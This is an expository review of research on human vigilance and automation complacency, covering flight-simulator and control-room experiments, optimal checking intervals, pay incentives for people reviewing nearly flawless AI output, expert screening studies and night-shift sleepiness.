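Looking for more known faults at once may make an operator's search less efficient. In their review of baggage screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report that people searching for two target colours spent more time looking at objects that matched neither. An alternative is to learn what normal looks like and investigate anything that departs from it. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with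 'targetless' search training* found that this kind of training made people better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. A plant operator might study how the level, flows and valve positions move together on an ordinary night, so that she notices an unfamiliar combination even if she cannot name the fault.

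## How reliable automation reduces checking

In most experiments on rare signals, the experimenter shows participants each picture they must judge. Control room operators choose what to look at, and most of the equipment on their screens is automated. An operator who has stopped opening the page with the second level gauge will miss a gap between the two gauges' readings, however willing she is to report one.

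### Flying, fuel and engine gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at catching its failures. Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the first experiment, they had to steer by hand to keep a marker on target, manage the fuel and watch engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine also monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant had to notice and respond.

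Reliability meant the share of malfunctions that the routine caught. Each ten-minute period had 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught 14 at the high setting and nine at the low one. The setting stayed the same throughout for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the constant setting noticed about 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with about 82% for people with the alternating setting.

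The gap opened after about 20 minutes. By then, people in the alternating group had seen the routine perform both well and badly, so they had a reason to keep checking the gauges. The others had seen steady performance and could give more of their attention to flying. Tiredness is a less likely explanation because both groups had been working for the same length of time.

In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy to see if people looked, and those who missed two thirds of them in the first experiment were probably looking at something else. The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for these misses, since it should also have appeared when people had only the gauges to watch.

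The experiments compared steady automation with changeable automation. The alternating routine caught 72% of malfunctions on average and the constantly poor one caught 56%, yet people monitored the alternating one better. The steadiness of the automation therefore seems to have affected monitoring more than its quality did. Even at the high setting, the routine failed twice every ten minutes, whereas a level sensor in a plant may fail once in several years.

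### A single failure

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, to bring the test closer to real conditions. Fewer people noticed the failure when they also had to fly the simulated aircraft. Fewer also noticed it when it happened in the last ten minutes than when it happened in the first ten.

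This design gives one yes-or-no result per person, which is too little to calculate anyone's sensitivity or criterion. The experimenter can't repeat the test on the same people, because someone who has just seen the automation fail will watch it differently. But the design does match the situation of an operator facing the first failure of a trusted instrument.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested how a system's reliability affects monitoring. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much thought the displays required, asked people how much they trusted the system, and included a single automation failure over three sessions.

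Monitoring got worse as reliability increased, and realistic levels of reliability impaired it severely. It also got worse as people gained experience with the system and was poorer on displays that demanded more thought. Trust rose with reliability in both studies.

Trust may have made people stop checking, but the rarity of failures could also explain the studies' results. A more reliable system fails less often, and people miss a larger share of rare signals even when they look straight at them. Greater reliability could therefore have reduced how often people checked, made them slower to believe what they saw, or both. A count of missed failures cannot separate these effects. The more reliable system also warranted more trust, so the rise in trust was not in itself a mistake.

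### How the habit of not looking builds up

Parasuraman and Manzey brought such findings together in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Their model begins with a tendency to rely on automation. Consistent, reliable equipment strengthens this tendency, which is also stronger in some people than in others.

This tendency does no harm until something else competes for the operator's attention. When the operator at the solvent vessel is busy, he looks at the second gauge less often, or glances at it without taking in the number. His knowledge of the vessel's state is then out of date, but he cannot notice this while the loop works.

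Nearly every check an operator skips on a reliable control loop is unnecessary. He saves time and suffers no penalty, so the next week he skips more. If the loop's sensor drifts, he will probably miss it. If he learns of the failure, he will trust the loop less and check it more, at least for a while.

This feedback helps explain why the review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and why simple practice did not remove it. People who practice on equipment that works mostly learn that they can skip checks without consequence. Bailey and Scerbo's participants, who got worse with experience, fit this pattern.

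The model also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's advice, or to do nothing because the aid has given no warning. Operators can make errors of omission, such as ignoring a rising level because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy pump because a diagnostic program wrongly reports a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and that both individuals and teams were prone to it.

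They describe which influences matter and in what order, without calculating how much checking will fall. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) goes further, using a computer simulation of a network of simple connected units to reproduce the basic loss of detection, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the recovery when people temporarily take back manual control. If such a simple mechanism can reproduce these results, they need not come from laziness or a careless attitude.

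### When checking less is the right choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. They argued that a missed fault is evidence of complacency only if she was checking less often than she should have been, so an investigator has to work out how often she should have checked.

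In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how often an operator should check an instrument. Suppose the operator checks it every T hours, and each check takes k, in money or in time from other work. The instrument fails r times per hour on average, and each failure causes a loss of L per hour until someone finds it. Suppose also, for now, that a check always reveals a failure and that failures are so rare that two never occur in the same interval.

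The checks cost k/T per hour. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours on average before the next one and costs LT/2. With r failures per hour, the total is:

cost per hour = k/T + rLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −k/T² + rL/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval and the lowest possible cost:

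best T = √(2k/(rL))

lowest cost per hour = √(2krL)

Both results depend on the square root of r. If failures become 100 times rarer, the operator should check a tenth as often, and the combined loss from checking and failures falls tenfold. But each failure goes unnoticed ten times as long and does ten times the damage.

Suppose a check of the second level gauge costs $2 of the operator's time and an undetected drift costs $10,000 an hour:

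| | One failure in 18 days | One failure in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Average time before detection | 13 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Damage per failure | $2,100 | $21,000 |
| Total cost per year, including checks | $84,000 | $8,400 |

The more reliable sensor is better for the plant. After its one failure in five years, however, an investigator may find $21,000 of damage and learn that the operator had not opened the page for hours. She checked as often as she should have, but the long gap looks like complacency.

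Her colleague, who looks only at the start of his 12-hour shift, checks too seldom by this standard. His policy costs about 61% more than the best one, or some $5,000 a year. Checking half or twice as often as the best policy requires raises the total cost by only 25%. An operator would need many years of records to notice that difference, so experience is a poor guide to the right interval.

Experience is also a poor guide to the failure rate. A sensor that fails at random once every two years on average still has a 5% chance of running for six years without a failure, which feels like proof that it is sound. At that failure rate, the best checking interval in the example would be 2.6 hours, but an operator who treats the clean record as a failure rate of zero would never check.

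The formula helps explain why other tasks matter so much. The loss from a check includes whatever goes wrong elsewhere while the operator is looking. In the 1993 experiments, people briefly stopped steering whenever they looked at the engine gauges. If the steering task made the loss from each look four times as large, the best interval between looks would double. When the gauges were the only task, a look caused almost no loss, and people could reasonably watch them all the time.

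Some of the reduced checking in the first experiment may therefore have been sensible. But probably not all of it was, because the people with constantly poor automation had the most failures to catch and should have checked more often than anyone else.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used data from an earlier experiment to measure how efficiently people divided their attention in this kind of flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but their efficiency improved over time, whereas complacency should have reduced it. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which seems to contradict the square-root formula.

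A time limit on each failure could produce such a result. Suppose a failure can be caught only within a window of w hours, and catching it is worth V. An operator who checks every T hours, where T is longer than w, will catch a fraction w/T of the failures. Her net gain per hour is:

(rVw − k)/T

If rVw is larger than k, she gains by shortening the interval until it equals w, but not by shortening it further. If rVw is smaller than k, she should never check. As reliability rises, the best interval therefore stays at w over a wide range, until failures become so rare that she should stop checking altogether.

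Many plant faults are more like a deadline than a steady hourly loss. At Buncefield, about two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the petrol spilling over. Finding the fault after one hour or two would have made little difference to the outcome, provided someone could still stop the flow. A supervisor who read the level every two hours would have seen the flat line at least once before the spill, although a check in the first few minutes would have revealed little. When a fault has a deadline and consequences like these, the interval between checks should depend on how fast the tank fills, and a better gauge would not justify lengthening it.

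Both formulas assume that an operator who checks will notice any fault present. If she has only an independent one-in-two chance of recognising a fault at each check, the average delay rises from T/2 to 3T/2. The best interval is then shorter by a factor of √3, so the operator in the example should check every 2.4 hours instead of every 4.2. Because rare faults are harder to recognise, more reliable equipment justifies a somewhat smaller reduction in checking than the square root implies.

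### Paying people to check an AI that is nearly always right

The calculation so far assumes that the operator minimises the plant's costs. If she bears the full effort of every check but only a hundredth of the loss from an undetected failure, the best interval between checks for her is 42 hours, ten times the plant's best interval of 4.2 hours.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call a version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a person who reviews the output of a reliable AI system puts effort into checking work that is almost always correct. The pay needed to keep her checking rises sharply as the system improves. A firm may then rationally delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last option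 resembles the alternating routine in the flight simulator, which people monitored better because its reliability repeatedly dropped.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e corrects the error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). The employer cannot see the effort and pays a reward R for each correct result. Extra effort improves the result only when the AI was wrong, so the worker stops where the extra reward equals the extra cost:

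R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The marks denote rates of change. If p falls by a factor of 100, R must rise by a factor of 100 to keep the effort the same.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the model with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in which case the worker chooses e = Rp, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the employer sets R at 8, sixteen times the cost of maximum effort, and then keeps it there while the AI improves:

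| AI error rate | Share of errors the worker corrects | Errors left in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 6.25% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

At first, improving the AI makes the final result worse, because the worker reduces her effort faster than the AI's errors decline. The result returns to its starting quality only when the AI is four times as accurate. It keeps improving after that, although by then the worker contributes almost nothing. At the lowest error rate, the employer would have to pay 800 per correct result to keep her correcting 80% of errors.

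Yin and colleagues proved that any bonus scheme based only on whether results are correct must eventually become unaffordable as errors become rarer. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the minimum cost they derived for schemes of any design doubles when errors fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000, while the minimum for a simple reward per correct result grows a hundredfold.

Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small random share ρ of tasks and pay the worker a bonus b for correcting each one. In the same illustration, her effort is ρ × b, whatever the AI's own error rate. If one task in 100 contains a planted error, a bonus of 80 keeps her correcting 80% of errors and costs the employer an average of 0.64 per task. This works only if she cannot recognise the planted errors without doing the check. Planting a false reading on a live plant display would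 also carry risks that planting a wrong label in a dataset does not.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but with workers whose effort followed the model's assumptions, so they did not measure how real people respond. Control room operators earn a salary rather than a reward for each correct reading, and many care about the safety of the people outside. The Wharton article asserts that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it rests on an economic argument, and neither model measures how strong those norms are.

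In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own information. People can therefore check less without trusting the machine too much, which supports Moray and Inagaki's warning against inferring attitudes from behaviour. The best policy in this experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

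*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that changed with the AI's confidence. The bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but increased mental load and lowered the share of tasks completed. In some cases, they led people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were. Similarly, a large enough bonus for overruling the automation might lead an operator to interfere with control loops that are working properly.

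Misjudging the AI's ability creates a separate problem, even for someone who wants the best overall result. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing each project carefully and completing more projects. If she knows how capable the AI is, a better AI always raises total output. If she overrates it, she withdraws effort too quickly, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

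Qi and Wang propose correcting the beliefs of workers who overrate the AI. That would not help the worker in the table above, who knows the error rate exactly and has little reason to act on it. An operator who skips checks because she thinks a sensor never fails needs to see its failure record. An operator who knows the record but loses an hour of other work whenever she checks needs her manager to make checking quicker or reward her for it.

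Even an operator with accurate beliefs and a strong incentive to check has limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) illustrates this with an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. A plant has the same problem if its owner uses more reliable automation to give each operator three times as many loops to watch. If each loop fails half as often, the operator still has 50% more failures to find and a third as much time for each loop.

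## Long quiet shifts in simulated and working control rooms

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than two hours, and many used students. Control room operators work much longer shifts and have years of practice on real equipment. Laboratory results might overstate the problem, because trained people do better on familiar displays, or understate it, because boredom has longer to build up on a full shift.

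Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four from real work: two on radar, one on airport baggage and one on breast screening. None of the four was in the control room of a plant or power grid. Control-room researchers have mostly put novices in front of a simulated plant for hours or measured trained operators for minutes.

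### Four hours with a simulated reactor

Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, tried to reproduce the length and inactivity of a quiet shift. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 36 people aged 18 to 29 each ran a simulated reactor for four hours. None had nuclear experience, and they trained by viewing a set of slides for 10 to 15 minutes. They sat three to a room so that they could talk, as a crew would, but each reactor had a different fault, so they could not solve one another's problems.

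Each participant had one alarm, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. They then had to find the right procedure in a binder and follow it step by step, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. Half of the participants worked in a "sterile" room, with nothing to do but the task. The other half could read, browse the internet or use their phones. Everyone received $200, and the best performer could earn another $250.

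| Alarm began after | Time left to clear it | Cleared, no distractions | Cleared, distractions allowed | Cleared overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 92% |
| 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 58% |
| 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 33% |

Overall, just over 77% of people without distractions cleared their alarm, compared with 44% of those with distractions. Thornburg and colleagues suspect that distractions do more harm the longer a person has been waiting. The table fits that idea, but with six people in each group, the differences within the two later rows could easily be due to chance.

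The second column explains much of the apparent decline over time. The session always ended after four hours, so people in the last group had only 30 minutes to clear their alarm. Across the whole experiment, people who cleared their alarm took 51 minutes on average, so most of the last group would probably have failed even if fully alert.

The same problem affects the middle group, though less severely. Somebody who needed 100 minutes to clear the alarm would have succeeded in the first group and failed in the second. The researchers concluded that one extra hour of waiting was enough to lower the success rate, but the shorter deadline could explain part of the drop. A fairer comparison would count how many people in each group cleared the alarm within 30 minutes. The researchers also suspected that short training and confusingly written procedures made the results more variable.

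The experiment provides even less evidence about unaided detection, because an alarm panel at the top of the screen signalled the fault, so nobody had to notice a reading gradually becoming abnormal. A person absorbed in a phone may have seen the alarm late, but the clearance time combines any such delay with the time spent finding and following the procedure. The result applies to an operator who has to deal with a tripped pump after hours of inactivity, but not to the supervisors at Buncefield, who had no alarm.

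Video cameras recorded where people looked. On average, they spent 49% of their time looking only at the main display, 7% dividing their attention between it and something else, and 44% on things unrelated to the task. People in the sterile room often looked around the laboratory, even though a question appeared on the screen every 20 minutes and they had to copy down readings every half hour. These interruptions may have helped keep them alert.

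The time people spent watching before the alarm did not predict how well they dealt with it. This is understandable, since the alarm alerted them to the fault. Had there been no alarm, how long they looked away at a stretch would have mattered more than the total time they looked away. Someone who looks away for two hours at a stretch may completely miss a drift that lasts for hours, while looking away for half of every minute still leaves many chances to see it.

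### Watching for changes during a reactor emergency

A research programme run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the University of Central Florida included detection among its tasks. In *Detection Tasks In Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Mercado (2016) had people work through a simulated emergency procedure whose steps involved checking a reading, operating a control or watching for a change. People found the watching more demanding and more distressing than the other work, and they detected fewer changes as a watching step went on, even though it lasted only five minutes.

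This decline was faster than the one Mackworth found with his clock, and it occurred on a display that represented a real type of reactor, so a realistic display does not by itself prevent a decline. But an emergency procedure requires concentrated watching in short bursts, which makes it more like the hardest laboratory tasks than like a quiet night shift.

The programme began with novices. To check whether its findings applied to trained people, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) tested formerly licensed operators on a full-sized analogue control room and on a smaller digital simulator, as reported in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*. A later report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, describes the former operators' workload as comparable to that of novices, with some differences in detail. The researchers had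 made the novices' job easier by removing 43% of the controls from their panels. Similar workload under those conditions does not show that novices and operators would miss the same share of faults.

Watkins and colleagues also compared two ways of automating the emergency procedures. Under "management by consent", the automation waits for the operator's approval before it acts. Under "management by exception", it acts unless the operator intervenes. Management by exception made some responses faster, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes made people feel more pressed for time, especially on the simpler tasks. People who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. These results come from emergencies rather than hours of normal running.

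### Grid controllers who recognise patterns

Experienced staff may find monitoring less tiring because they have learned what to look for. A controller on an electricity network might know that a certain pattern of failed circuit breakers usually means a particular fault. Psychologists call such a learned link between a feature and an event a cue, and call the ability to pick up and apply these links cue utilisation. Recognising a pattern should take less working memory than reasoning through every reading. If watching uses up a limited supply of attention, people who rely on cues should be able to keep watching for longer.

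Small, Wiggins and Loveday (2014), in *Cue-based processing capacity, cognitive load and the completion of simulated short-duration vigilance*, gave operators from an Australian electricity transmission company and engineering students a short vigilance task that simulated power system control. Cue utilisation was related to response times over successive trials, even after the researchers allowed for experience. They considered this consistent with resource theory. The test was short by design, so it cannot show whether the advantage lasts through a shift.

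Later studies examined distribution controllers, who run the networks that deliver power to homes and businesses. Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, describe the test that measures their cue utilisation. Controllers find the trouble spot on a substation diagram as fast as they can, and name the condition shown on another diagram after that diagram has disappeared. They rate how closely pairs of phrases such as "overhead lines" and "low voltage" are related. They also decide which facts matter in an incident, such as a hot air balloon caught in the wires, and which information to look up first when time is short.

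In *Cue utilisation predicts control room operators' performance* (2019), distribution controllers took this test and then searched power network displays for an extended period. Across two experiments, those with higher cue utilisation responded faster on average but were no more accurate. The researchers took the faster responses as a sign of a greater capacity to sustain the search. A faster average does not establish that, because these controllers may have been faster from the start and slowed down just as much as the others.

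Sturman and colleagues studied 38 controllers doing their normal jobs in four working control rooms. All were men, with an average of nearly nine years in the role. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and a small light sensor above the right eyebrow for 20 minutes near the start of a shift and another 20 minutes towards the end. They monitored the network on three or four screens, made routine adjustments and responded to anything unusual.

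The sensor shines near-infrared light a couple of centimetres into the front of the brain. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the sensor can estimate the oxygen level in that region. The level tends to rise during mentally demanding work. Sturman's team compared each controller's level at work with his level while he sat quietly beforehand.

Oxygenation rose by 2.2% in the 24 controllers with lower cue utilisation and by 1.1% in the 14 with higher cue utilisation. In the later session, the figures were 2.2% and 1.0%. The researchers had adjusted for how demanding the controllers said their work was, so busier shifts in one group probably don't fully explain the difference. The groups also had similar years of experience as controllers. The eye-tracking measures showed no difference between them.

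These results suggest that some controllers do the same work with less mental effort, but they do not show that anyone was running out of attention. If the group with lower cue utilisation had been using up a limited resource faster, the gap between the groups might have widened during each session. However, the researchers found no reliable change in either group over the 20 minutes. They analysed the two sessions separately because the interval between them varied, so the study does not measure how much anyone changed over a shift.

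An oxygen reading also cannot show whether a controller would have noticed a fault. A small rise might mean that he was monitoring efficiently or that he had stopped thinking about the network. A large rise might come from concentrating hard on one problem while another developed on the next screen. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would also have needed to record missed faults, and 20 minutes of normal work may not include any.

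### Radar displays with more to watch

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took an interest in the problem in the 1970s, when it expected computers to take over much of air traffic control. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) asked 48 male students to monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. A label showed each aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. Twenty times an hour, an altitude changed to 999, which the students took to be a malfunction that the computer had missed. The false reading stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

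The students missed one of 1,920 signals. Average response time was 2.5 seconds for those watching four aircraft, 3.7 seconds for those watching eight, and 7.6 seconds for those watching 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft slowed down as the session went on.

Most of the students' slowing came from a few very late responses. On average, each student's longest delay rose from 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 seconds in the last. Their fastest responses did not become reliably slower. Thackray and colleagues concluded that people could still respond quickly but had more frequent lapses of attention. Some students also closed their eyes between a signal and their response, but only for 2.4 seconds on average, which is too short to explain the longest delays.

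Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found a much larger effect in an earlier experiment, which the FAA researchers reviewed. With 32 symbols to watch and 36 signals an hour, average response times rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes, and the longest rose from 24 to 46. The slowing disappeared when signals came more than twice as often. People may look less carefully when very few of their looks reveal anything, but this explanation does not fit one of Adams's experiments, in which people slowed by only about a second over three hours even with 36 symbols to watch.

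A 20-second delay hardly matters for a tank that takes hours to overflow, but it could matter a great deal on a power grid, where one failure can quickly lead to another. A greater worry is that lapses may become longer when signals are much rarer than 20 an hour. The FAA researchers thought that operators who intervened far less often than the students in their study might struggle to stay attentive, but they did not test this.

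### Automated trains and the things drivers stopped watching

Control room operators have to watch equipment that runs itself, whereas the radar students only had to spot a number. *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005), a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), came closer to control room work. It analysed data from 12 people, mostly MIT students, who had three hours of training on a high-speed train simulator. Each made three round trips of 45 minutes. They drove one trip manually. On another, the train held a speed they had set, and on the third, the automation handled both acceleration and braking.

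On average, two pieces of equipment failed per trip. A motor failure showed on the gauges for 12 seconds and an overheating bearing for 20 seconds, after which the fault cleared itself. Results for all 12 people and all three kinds of trip were as follows:

| | First 15 minutes | Second 15 minutes | Last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, out of 27 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| False alarms | 5 | 6 | 0 |

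The decline in detections was small but statistically significant. Marinakos and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity and attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting failures. Their evidence is a little weaker than it looks because they measured sensitivity with A′, which can be misleading when the criterion changes, and their index of the criterion automatically takes its most cautious value when there are no false alarms. Still, false alarms disappeared in the last 15 minutes, as one would expect if people had become more reluctant to report a failure.

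People were no worse at spotting equipment failures with full automation, detecting 22 of 27, compared with 21 when driving manually and 18 when the train only held a set speed. These differences could be due to chance, but one driver explained that full automation let him check the other gauges systematically because he no longer had to adjust the speed. When the experimenters paused the simulator and blanked the screens, people under full automation knew the bearing temperature best but gave the least accurate answers about the train's speed, which the automation was controlling.

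The automation could not respond to a stalled car on the track, so the driver had to brake. People stopped closer to the car with either kind of automation than when they drove manually. One driver stopped 311 feet short of it under manual control but only 14 feet short under full automation. The researchers thought that people using automation lost time checking their speed before deciding how hard to brake.

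Partial automation had its own drawbacks. In this experiment, the speed control was awkward to set, so people kept looking at the speedometer. In a companion FRA study, response times to failures varied more under partial automation, and people tended to watch events outside the train instead of the instruments. Automation therefore changed where people looked, in a direction that depended on how the controls worked. Similarly, a chemical plant operator might use the time saved by an automatic level controller to check pumps and temperatures more often, but lose track of the level itself.

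Most drivers found full automation the least work, but three quarters also found it the most stressful, and two thirds preferred to drive manually. They made only three short trips, and the failures they faced came far more often than real ones do. After months of uneventful journeys, drivers might feel less stress and also check less.

### Experts doing their real jobs

Professionals who know that a miss could lead to a death might stay attentive longer than students. The best evidence comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 specialists who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. Two specialists examined each woman's images independently, and the researchers followed the women for three years to find cancers that both had missed.

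The specialists' detection of cancer did not measurably fall as they examined up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. This took most of them over two hours. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. As in the train experiment, people became more reluctant to report a signal, but this did little harm because the specialists had been so willing to report at the start.

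In one part of the trial, the two specialists examined the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain the result. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, which they did because specialists who chose to work for longer might have been better or faster to begin with. The data don't rule out a modest decline in detection. Compounded over 200 cases, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer to a rise of 3%.

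The other studies of real work had mixed results. A brief wartime report found that radar operators' detections fell after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 when they searched for aircraft. A later study that mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data found no decline among 16 radar operators. Airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, taking breaks whenever they wanted, detected as many planted threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norway, radiologists' detection rate fell by about 5% over 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%.

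Radiologists and baggage screeners have an advantage over control room operators because each new image prompts a decision. They can also often slow down or stop when tired. Nothing prompts an operator to open the page with the second level gauge, and she cannot leave the plant unattended. The screening results show that experts can keep finding rare signals for hours under favourable conditions, but not that they will keep looking without such prompts.

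### How closely the laboratory task resembles the job

Critics have long argued that real watchkeeping seldom resembles Mackworth's clock. Thackray's report cites Elliott, who pointed out in 1960 that studies using close simulations of radar and sonar had never found the decline typical of laboratory experiments. Others objected that real signals are often easy to see and last a long time, and that operators scan many displays and make complicated decisions. Hancock similarly claims that the experiment itself produces the decline.

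Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), of Delft University of Technology, made the comparison more exact in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*. They used the most cited work on vigilance from each decade since the 1940s to break the classic task down into 18 features, and counted how many of these appeared in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance.

The 39 tasks that consisted of actual driving had 36% of the features on average, and the closest match had 12 of the 18. The other 30 tasks, such as pressing a button at the sound of a tone, averaged 64%. The driving average is low partly because the original publications left 46% of the features unspecified, so the true overlap could be anywhere from 36% to 82%. The publications gave a signal rate for only about a fifth of the driving tasks, although it is one of the conditions that matter most in the laboratory.

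Cabrall and colleagues did not examine control rooms, but their list works for them too. Four of the features are basic to any monitoring job: an observer, signals, harmless events and a task. The other 14 describe them in more detail:

| Feature of the classic task | Quiet control room |
|---|---|
| The observer is alone | No, there is usually a crew |
| Signals are rare | Yes, far rarer than in most experiments |
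| Signals come at unpredictable times | Yes |
| Signals may appear in different places | Yes |
| Signals are hard to perceive | Yes for a drifting sensor, no for a tripped pump |
| Signals are clear to someone who knows to look | Usually, except for faults that nobody foresaw |
| Signals are brief | Seldom, as many faults last for minutes or hours |
| Harmless events look like signals | Often, as when metering error resembles drift |
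| Harmless events are frequent | Sometimes, but slow by laboratory standards |
| The task lasts a long time | Yes |
| The observer gets no feedback | Mostly true of misses, but not of false alarms |
| The task is monotonous | Partly, as operators have other duties |
| The observer must compare events with memory | Depends on the screen |
| Each signal needs a set response | Yes for most alarms, no for an odd reading |

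A quiet control room therefore clearly shares eight of the 18 features, including the four basic ones, and lacks two. The other eight vary with the plant, the fault and the display. The list leaves out some things that matter at work, such as sleepiness at night and the operator's freedom to choose what to look at.

Which features match is more informative than how many do. Detection declined most steeply in laboratory tasks with brief signals, rapid events and comparisons with memory, and a slow fault on a well-designed screen involves none of these. But faults in a plant are rarer and less predictable than the signals in almost any experiment. Because slow faults are rare and nothing prompts operators to check for them, a plant manager has more reason to expect operators to overlook them throughout the shift than to expect a sharp drop in detection after half an hour. The radar and train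 experiments are a better guide to a pressure spike that lasts a few seconds on a crowded screen, and in those experiments lapses became longer or misses more common with time.

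## Night work, sleepiness and long hours

The experiments with simulated reactors, radar screens and trains lasted a few hours at most, and none kept people at work through the night, but operators have to watch plants all night. An operator may lose track of the display at five in the morning because she is bored or has been watching for too long, but she may also be falling asleep.

### Why the low point comes before dawn

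Sleepiness depends on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day. The need for sleep builds during waking hours and falls during sleep. An internal clock also raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, a cycle called the circadian rhythm. According to *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators* (Jensen, 2015), body temperature and alertness are both lowest from about 3 a.m. until 6 or 7 a.m. Daylight keeps the clock set to a daytime schedule, so it adjusts slowly, if at all, when somebody starts a week of night shifts.

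The Swedish sleep researcher Torbjörn Åkerstedt and his colleague Simon Folkard combined these influences in a model that now helps airlines plan crew rosters. Åkerstedt (2024), in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, gives its basic form as a sum:

alertness = S + C

S falls with time awake and recovers during sleep, while C follows the body clock. The full model also allows for grogginess just after waking. Åkerstedt, Folkard and Portin (2004) point out that irregular working hours would not be a problem without the body clock.

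A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Let S start at 14 on waking and fall by 0.3 an hour, and let C swing between +3 at 5 p.m. and −3 at 5 a.m. An operator gets up at 8 a.m., does not nap, and works her first night shift:

| Clock time | Hours awake | S | C | Alertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 15 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 03:00 | 19 | 8.3 | −2.6 | 5.7 |
| 05:00 | 21 | 7.7 | −3.0 | 4.7 |
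| 07:00 | 23 | 7.1 | −2.6 | 4.5 |
| 11:00 | 27 | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |

Her alertness is lowest at about 6:30 a.m., an hour and a half after her body clock's low point, because the time she has been awake is still increasing. By 11 a.m. she is more alert than she was at 5, despite six more hours without sleep. If she had slept until 3 p.m. and woken fully rested, her score at 5 a.m. would have been 6.8 instead of 4.7, but her alertness would still have dipped before dawn.

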